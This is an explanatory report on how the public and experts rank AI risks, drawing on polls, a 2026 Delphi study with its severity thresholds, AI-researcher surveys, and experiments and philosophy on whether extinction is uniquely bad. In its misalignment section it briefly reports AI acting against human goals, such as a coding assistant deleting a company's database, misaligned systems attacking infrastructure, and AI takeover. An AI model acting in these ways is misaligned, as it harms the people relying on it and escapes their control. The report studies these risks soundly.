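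*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain, between 31 July and 2 August 2024, to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). AI, with 9%, was about level with natural disasters. Because the question was only about extinction, every answer is equally severe, and the order reflects what people think is likely, or at least what comes to mind.

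The order depends on how researchers group the causes. When Elsey and Moss combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, that category overtook all environmental causes, 75% to 65%. More people choose AI when they can pick it from a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% chose it, although most respondents seem to have picked only two causes. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that they would look silly for writing it down.

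These surveys come from Europe and the United States. Their order may not hold in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most people live.

### Changes since 2025

Americans have become more negative about AI in general. The clearest evidence comes from pollsters who repeated a question word for word.

| What people said | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April | 55% in March, 53% in September |
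| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% | Nearly 40% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Bentley-Gallup) | 73% | 79% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% in June | 52% in June |

Quinnipiac recorded the largest rise, 11 points by March, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). That was before the events of September. The Pew Research Center (2026) recorded the smallest rise when it asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited or more concerned. The change was two points and could be chance, since the 2026 survey alone had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September could also be chance. In that poll, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August,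 but the margin of error was 3 points.

The feeling may be getting stronger as well as more common. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026. But opinion has not moved steadily in one direction. Gallup describes the decline in 2026 as following two years of improving attitudes. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that comparable polling over long periods is rare.

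None of the repeated questions is about extinction, takeover or dictatorship. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw growing concern about particular harms such as job losses and deepfakes, but no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. The September polls found a lot of concern about human survival, but no earlier poll used the same wording, so they don't show how much of that concern is new.

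### Differences between groups

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but the gap between the parties is smaller for extinction than for many other harms. In YouGov's survey in February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that technology would end humanity. The shares concerned about technology's effect on the environment were 75% and 39%, and about its effect on economic inequality, 70% and 44%. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Equal shares of both groups called that outcome almost certain.

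The partisan gap is wider on broader questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were "very serious". The question did not name a risk, so Democrats may have been thinking of inequality or the environment more often than extinction.

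Young adults have turned against AI quickly, but polls disagree about whether they expect more job losses than older people do. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, still slightly below the share among all adults. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also found younger people somewhat less likely to expect job losses. But in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs. The evidence on AI as a whole is more consistent. Nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds in the Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

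Trippenbach and colleagues found that people with less money worry more about AI across their five countries, and an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found the same in the United States. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 56% of people with incomes under $50,000 worried about jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. In Sweden, education was the strongest predictor of attitudes, and more educated people were more likely to be optimists. They might expect to gain most from AI, or to cope best with its effects.

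The differences between men and women are less consistent. Women in the five-country survey were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. But in Sweden, men were more likely than women to be among those who expected serious harm rather than among the optimists. In Britain, men seemed slightly more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, though Elsey and Moss could not rule out a difference of zero.

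Chapman found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Familiarity may reduce fear, but confident people may also be more willing to use AI. Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to fear of extinction. In YouGov's survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

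## How experts rank the risks, and where they differ from voters

Job losses are the top AI concern in many public polls, but the experts in a large 2026 study were more concerned about weapons, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Experts also disagree with one another, and survey results depend heavily on who counts as an expert and what counts as a catastrophe. In the 2026 study, for example, a $100 billion financial loss counted as the same level of harm as a million deaths.

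### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers between rounds. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's earlier ratings and read one another's reasons in anonymous comments.

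The 24 risks came from a classification that combines 74 earlier lists. Many are causes of harm rather than outcomes. "Competitive dynamics", for instance, means that companies or countries race one another and release unsafe AI, which could lead to almost any of the other harms. Neither extinction nor permanent dictatorship has its own entry, so we can learn more from the study about possible routes to catastrophe than about which catastrophe would be worst.

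Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, at 34, while 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

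Saeri and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and used the average as their measure of severity. Because the average includes how likely each level is, it is closer to expected harm than to severity alone. These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Average score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
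| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

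Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. These chances can't be added together, because a single catastrophe, such as one caused by an AI-designed biological weapon, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

False information is in the top five despite its lower chance of catastrophe because the average gives a lot of weight to likely but moderate harms. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3), while another has a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of negligible harm. The first scores 3 and the second only 1.8. But "substantial" harm means at most 99 deaths and "catastrophic" harm can mean more than a million, so the second risk could cause over 2,000 times as many expected deaths.

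### What remained after mitigation

Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%, while power centralization and "inequality & unemployment" were at 11%. Competitive dynamics was just behind power centralization under business as usual, but well below it with mitigations. A government planning new safeguards might therefore rank the risks differently from one that expected none.

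However, the experts had to imagine the safeguards themselves, so one might have pictured better testing by AI companies and another binding regulation. Environmental harm's rank is also based on the smallest group of raters, who may be unusually worried about their own field.

Three of the risks are close to outcomes that people often compare with extinction.

**Misalignment** means that AI systems act against human goals or values. It is the closest item to AI takeover, but it also includes much smaller failures, such as a coding assistant that deletes a company's database. The experts' estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9% with mitigation, though they disagreed sharply. One expected that by 2030 AI could do software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another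 doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own.

Experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigation, two percentage points more than misalignment. Some thought inequality was too deeply rooted in economic systems for modest measures to remove. But the gap between the two risks is small, and it may depend on how easily a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe.

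The estimated chance of catastrophe from **loss of human agency** was between 5% and 10% after mitigation, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others exceeded 10%. The five-year horizon probably lowers this figure, because gradual disempowerment could take decades. One expert thought the best opportunities to prevent the worst cases might all fall within the next five years. Someone who agrees could consistently estimate a low chance of catastrophe by 2030 and still want urgent action.

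### The experts' top concerns

The order was different when all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list.

| Risk | Share of experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Even the most popular choice was a top concern for only about a quarter of the panel. Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from the list, although both were in the top five by average score. So is inequality and unemployment, which is the clearest contrast with the public polls. The format may explain part of that contrast, since polls often let people say they are worried about everything.

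Personal stakes may also matter. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to them.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to privacy and democracy. A harm was catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a $100 billion loss was catastrophic even if nobody died.

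If a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally bad, each death equals a loss of $100,000. Governments use far higher values when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used $13.2 million per death for 2023. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

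At that value, a million deaths would be as bad as a loss of $13.2 trillion, which is 132 times the study's $100 billion threshold. A loss of $100 billion would equal about 7,600 deaths, which the study's scale for physical harm would rate one level lower, as "severe". Many countries use lower values than the United States, but even a tenth of the American figure would be 13 times the value per death that the study's thresholds imply.

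The implied value of a life also changes from one level to the next:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | About $1 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $10,000 at the top of the range |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 at the bottom of the range |

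Saeri and colleagues adapted existing scales of harm and tested them on six experts. The threshold for a catastrophic loss was originally $10 billion, but the testers thought this was too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion raised the implied value of a life tenfold, though the researchers had not set out to put a price on life. The change also left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked which level to choose for them.

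The thresholds are only minimums, so an expert who put 10% on a catastrophe might have been imagining a loss of many trillions of dollars. Even so, economic harms count as catastrophic more easily than deadly ones on this scale. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic on the scale, even though it could happen in a society that was flourishing overall.

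Another expert thought AI-related financial scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold, which they gave as $20 billion a year. They had apparently divided $100 billion by the five years the question covered. On that reading, ordinary fraud can add up to a catastrophe over time, without any single disaster.

Political harms raise the opposite problem. Saeri and colleagues themselves doubt that the thresholds are equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a 1% chance of lock-in would be as bad as the certain loss of a million lives, but the scale puts lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, the minimum for a catastrophe. Extinction is at that level too, although it would kill about 8,000 times as many people.

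The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to which outcome is worst. Saeri and colleagues argue that many approaches to managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That conclusion is much stronger for a million deaths than for a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy. The figures don't distinguish between these outcomes.

### What "power centralization" meant

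Experts ranked power centralization high, but the item also covered the unfair distribution of benefits, and its description doesn't mention coups, dictators or rule that nobody can end. Its rank therefore isn't clear evidence that experts fear an AI-enabled dictatorship.

Several of the published comments are also about wealth. One expert noted that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Another worried that countries in the global south would fall further behind. A third imagined dominant firms driving young AI companies out of business. One comment came closer to political control, describing a government that bought data from the largest AI companies and used it for surveillance.

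The risk of dictatorship could still have affected the ratings, because authoritarian lock-in counted as a catastrophic harm. The 18% chance of catastrophe doesn't show how much it did.

### The same questions for experts and voters

The best evidence for comparing experts and voters directly is an older survey, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues conducted in October 2023. Both groups rated existential outcomes as less likely than economic ones but higher in impact. Respondents used one slider to rate how likely each of the 18 scenarios was within "a decade or two" and another to rate its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

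Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, with a larger gap for impact (a regression coefficient of 0.649, against 0.306 for likelihood). This alone wouldn't change the ranking, because raising every scenario's rating by the same amount keeps the order the same.

But some gaps were larger than others. Compared with experts, voters thought misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI-designed weapons, was especially damaging and somewhat more likely. They also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell which group was closer to the truth. AI researchers may have a professional interest in playing down the dangers of their own work, and voters may react strongly to vivid threats such as terrorism.

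The existential scenarios were extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a "dystopia" in which advanced AI, rather than a human dictator, replaces the world's governments with a system that most people would not accept. People who rated the dystopia's impact highly also tended to give high impact ratings to the collapse of civilisation (a correlation of 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters) and to extinction (0.73 and 0.66).

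These correlations suggest that both groups saw the three scenarios as similar kinds of disaster, but they don't indicate which scenario each group thought was worst. The impact slider also couldn't have shown very large differences, because it stopped at "catastrophic".

For the scenario closest to a human dictatorship, the likelihood and impact questions described different outcomes. The likelihood question asked whether a country's lead in AI would create an imbalance of global power that favoured authoritarianism. The impact question asked how much it would matter to lose "an AI race". An American voter could answer the impact question by thinking about lost trade or military strength, without imagining life under a dictator.

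The wording also changed for financial harm. Respondents judged the likelihood of a "global financial meltdown" but the impact of "financial problems", which sound much milder. For extinction, they judged the likelihood and impact of the same outcome. This mismatch may have made the gap in impact between economic and existential scenarios look larger than it was.

Experts and voters also seem to connect the scenarios differently. Experts who thought authoritarianism or a war between great powers would be very damaging tended to say the same about existential scenarios. Voters who expected greater harm from cyberattacks or a breakdown in reliable information tended to expect greater economic harm too. They may have seen these threats mainly as dangers to their livelihoods.

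The expert sample was small and possibly unrepresentative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and offered them a $50 gift card, but only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. Their average age was 32. With such a low response rate, the sample could easily contain too many researchers who were very worried about AI, or too many who thought the worries were exaggerated.

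### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues' survey reached far more researchers, 2,778 in all, but it also dates from 2023. A newer wave exists, and in July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. By the end of October 2025, the blog of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, listed a new post about its methods but no new results. The 2023 wave still appears to be the newest one published.

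The median answer on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a much higher mean of 16.2%, based on 1,321 answers. The median better describes a typical researcher because the minority who think disaster is very likely raise the mean.

Using the survey's median rather than its mean can change a ranking. Suppose someone thinks mass unemployment is 40% likely and takes the probability of extinction or disempowerment from this survey. Extinction or disempowerment then has the greater expected harm if it is more than 8 times as bad as mass unemployment using the median, or more than about 2.5 times as bad using the mean.

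News headlines left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### Who counts as an expert

Other groups give far higher estimates than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. They were presumably more interested in the danger than most people, and not all of them were experts. They also answered a slightly different question, which offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number.

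Selection can have a similar effect among people who work on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one group of forecasters as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expected AI to match humans by 2040. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, at most about half of the researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

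The Delphi panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, each with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some were invited directly or recommended by colleagues, and others volunteered. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the panel included government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers at large companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only two people were from Africa.

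These specialists may know more about particular dangers than a typical machine-learning researcher. But people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to specialize in its risks. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do.

In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures. Part of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one of those tournaments required at least 800 million deaths. A panel that counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe should give a much higher number, even if it is no more pessimistic about AI.

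In the Delphi study, different but overlapping groups of experts rated different risks. There were 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks, 66 on inequality and unemployment, and 34 on environmental harm. If one group was unusually worried about its own subject, that risk would rise in the ranking even if nobody who had studied all three thought it was the greatest danger. Selection that made every expert equally more worried would raise all the estimates without changing their order.

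## Whether people judge extinction to be uniquely bad

The scale in the 2026 Delphi study put the death of every human in the same category as the death of a million people. Many philosophers think this leaves out the most important difference, because extinction would also prevent all future births. In experiments, most laypeople don't treat that difference as decisive unless researchers draw their attention to the future.

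### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

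His reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history lasted one day, civilisation so far would have taken less than half a second. A war that killed everyone would end this history, not just interrupt it as a war that killed 99% would.

The answer sets a minimum for the severity ratio between extinction and near-extinction. Let N be how bad near-extinction is compared with no catastrophe, and E how bad extinction is. The step from near-extinction to extinction is then E − N, and it is the greater difference only if:

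**E − N > N, which means E > 2N**

In this research, someone who finds extinction "uniquely bad" thinks it is more than twice as bad as near-extinction, and therefore more than twice as bad as any milder disaster from which humanity recovers. The comparison doesn't cover permanent tyranny, under which humanity survives but may still lose its future.

If only deaths count, extinction is less than twice as bad as any catastrophe that kills more than half of all people. It is 1.01 times as bad as killing 99% and 1.25 times as bad as killing 80%. Counting lost future lives can make the ratio far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential. If each of those lost lives counts as much as a death today, and the world population is 8 billion, extinction would be about 1.6 million times as bad as a catastrophe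 that killed 80%.

### The 2019 experiments

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

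In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad. When asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, participants gave an average answer of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

In the main study, 1,251 British participants each saw one of five versions of the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater. The control was the plain version. In the zebra version, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children. The fourth version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. In the last version, humanity went on to have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless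 everyone died.

Schubert and colleagues repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
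| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction held in all three samples of ordinary people. The exception was the group focused on existential risk, where most people found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This group was small and 86% male, and its members came from the effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. They had probably met Parfit's argument before, so their answers don't show whether they joined the cause because of this belief or learned it after joining.

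Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, and that more people notice the loss of the species when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies. This can only be part of the explanation, because even in the sterilisation version fewer than half of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad, and the rise from 19% to 29% in the American sample could have been chance.

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. That was 17% of the British control group and 34% of the student control group, and the student share seems too large to be explained by careless clicking. Some of these people may have thought that the survivors of an 80% catastrophe would be worse off than the dead. If everyone left out is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the students' figure falls from 37% to 24%, close to the British public's.

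The 77% figure for a very good future needs the most caution. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, called this version "very strong" and said a weaker one might persuade fewer people. The Unjournal, which commissions expert reviews of published research, asked in an online comment whether it was a bit like leading the witness. This version also changed several things at once: it made the future wonderful, guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and stressed that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

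None of the five versions mentioned AI, and the results may not apply to AI catastrophes. Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors being able to rebuild, and Greenblatt expects the survivors of an AI takeover to be powerless.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on a large scale since. The main follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), left the comparison with survivable catastrophes to future research. It does show what people think is bad about extinction and how much priority they give to preventing it.

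Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within about a century would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad, and 6.5% to 9% called it good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Two of these three concern more than the immediate victims, so people recognise the long-term loss when they see it on a list.

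People don't rank extinction above everything else. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority", but when a different sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its ranks varied more than they would have if people had ranked the issues at random, which suggests that many put it near the top and many near the bottom.

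Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while people thought the actual likelihood was 5% and 15%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how participants divided limited resources between extinction and other issues.

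A short course in multiplying likelihood by severity didn't raise the priority people gave to extinction either, though it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed rather than calculated from likelihood and severity.

Other psychologists have studied longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a major moral priority. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) found that people who scored higher on a scale of longtermist beliefs judged extinction more negatively, even when it was far in the future. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that philosophical arguments for longtermism made people more supportive of protecting future generations. Opinions about the future can change, even though the two exercises Coleman and colleagues tried didn't change people's priorities.

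### Whether the future would be long enough to matter

The argument that extinction is uniquely bad has three premises: humanity could have a long future, that future would be good, and its loss counts morally. The first is the easiest to defend, because the argument doesn't depend on humanity lasting a billion years.

Suppose that ten billion people are born each century, that each lost life counts as much as a death, and that humanity recovers fully from a catastrophe that kills 80%. Ignoring births lost during the recovery, the severity ratio depends on the length of the future like this:

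| Future that extinction would prevent | Lives lost, including 8 billion deaths | Severity ratio to an 80% catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 8 billion | 1.25 |
| 400 years | 48 billion | 7.5 |
| 2,000 years | 208 billion | About 33 |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10^16 | About 1.6 million |

According to Good Good Good's *New study*, Americans think society and government should take into account people living 16 or 17 generations ahead, or about 400 to 425 years, which roughly matches the 400-year row. The 2,000-year row shows how long humanity could expect to survive if the risk of extinction stayed at 5% per century, the median American estimate for this century. Even these short futures put the ratio well above 2. Reaching 2 would take only 4.8 billion future lives, fewer than the births in half a century.

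Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may favour the near term because they reasonably prefer more certain outcomes. This preference could justify giving the far future much less weight, but the next fifty years are not uncertain enough to justify the same discount. Someone who denies that extinction is uniquely bad therefore needs a reason other than doubt about how long the future will last.

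One such reason is doubt about aggregation, the practice of adding up the value of separate lives. If every life adds the same amount, the totals soon outweigh every other consideration. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calculates that, if future generations count, a tolerable risk of destroying the planet would have to be far below 1 in 10^22 per year, which few human activities could guarantee.

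Ordinary people don't seem to add up lives this way. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) asked Americans how much better a world would become if it gained one extremely happy person. On a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means much better, the average answer was 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world that already had ten billion people. If each extra life matters less as the population grows, a huge future is worth less than adding up its lives would suggest.

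*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds (2020)* measures the importance of avoiding existential catastrophe by the largest welfare sacrifice the present generation should accept to avoid it. Some philosophers care about average rather than total welfare, and on their view future people make the world better only if they raise the average. Avoiding existential catastrophe could then make things worse, if future people would be worse off on average than everyone else who ever lives.

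Parfit examined a compromise in which the quality of life always matters but the value of having more people has an upper limit within any period. A limit for each century does little to weaken his argument about extinction, since extinction would remove the value of a great many centuries. But he found a different problem with the compromise, which is that it can't plausibly limit how bad suffering is, because one more person in agony is just as bad however many others are suffering.

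Suppose that in an enormous population, one person in every ten billion has a life of misery and everyone else flourishes. If they all live in the same century, the good reaches its limit while the bad keeps growing, so the outcome counts as very bad. If the same lives are spread over many centuries, the good outweighs the bad in each one, so the outcome counts as very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and rejected the view. A single limit for all of history would weaken the case against extinction much more, but it has a similar flaw, because a long enough future would count as bad even if nearly everyone in it lived well.

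### Whether the future would be good

Bostrom argues that a technologically advanced humanity will either destroy itself or use its powers to improve life greatly, so if it survives, its future should be much better than the present. Persson and Savulescu (2024) are less hopeful in *On the prospects of longtermism*. They accept that people seldom harm others for its own sake, but argue that harming is easier than helping, so accidents are more likely to do harm than good, and people who try to benefit themselves and their families will tend to harm strangers in the process.

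Parfit later became less sure. In his last book before his death, he asks whether the good in human history will outweigh the bad and leans towards yes without settling the question, according to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, people thought the future would be about as good as the present (4.48 on a scale where 4 meant equally good). Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). This fits the finding that the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose to 77% when the researchers told them the future would be wonderful.

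People also want a world to contain considerably more happiness than suffering before they think it is worth having. Caviola and colleagues described a world in which some people always felt as if they were falling in love and the others as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 75% of people would have to be happy for this world to be better than no world. When the researchers specified that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, participants still wanted about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering.

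These weights can decide whether survival is worth having. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally intense bad one:

| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |

A longer future would multiply all three results without changing their signs, so extinction would seem far worse to somebody in the first row and survival far worse to somebody in the third. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses the same experiments to argue that the public's views support focusing on preventing futures with many miserable beings.

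It is uncertain whether the public weighs suffering more heavily. In a summary of two expert reviews of the study, David Reinstein of The Unjournal reports that one reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suggests asking what share of unhappy people would make the world "overall negative". If people require a clear majority before calling a world good or bad, the 75% may reflect the question's wording more than how they weigh suffering. The other reviewer doubts that people who have never chosen between populations have settled views to measure.

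### Whether a lost future counts

Some philosophers deny that losing the future is a reason against extinction, even if that future would be long and happy. On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A person who never exists doesn't miss anything, so the empty future is worse for nobody. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

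In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position through contractualism, which judges acts by the objections individuals could raise to them. She argues that extinction can be wrong only because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes existing people, not because it prevents future births or ends civilisation. If so, a painless and voluntary end to humanity might not be wrong, whereas a war that killed 80% of people would be terrible.

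Parfit replied that person-affecting principles fail in other cases. Large policy choices change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people are born. Suppose a country picks a cheap but risky energy policy, and centuries later an accident kills thousands. If those victims had lives worth living and would never have existed under the safer policy, the choice was not worse for any of them. Parfit thought there must still be a moral objection to the choice, and that a person-affecting principle couldn't supply one. He called this the Non-Identity Problem.

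This reply weakens person-affecting views but doesn't show that failing to create a happy person is a loss. Someone could object to the accident because it kills people who exist by then, and still see nothing wrong with a future that contains nobody. Parfit admitted he hadn't found a theory that solved the problem without absurd results elsewhere. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) attacks the person-affecting view more directly, by challenging the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist.

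People can also mourn the lost future without counting unborn people. Parfit pointed to those who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a related view, held by the philosopher Johann Frick, that extinction is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole. Someone who holds either view can judge extinction far worse than near-extinction, even if they don't think adding happy people improves the world.

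The public seems to lean mildly against neutrality. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 157 Americans judged that one extra happy person made a world of a million people better (5.06 out of 7) and that one extra unhappy person made it worse (3.08). But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether a new happy person improves the world, the average answer was 4.45, not far above the neutral point. Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality in general, because their answers may depend on which populations they are comparing.

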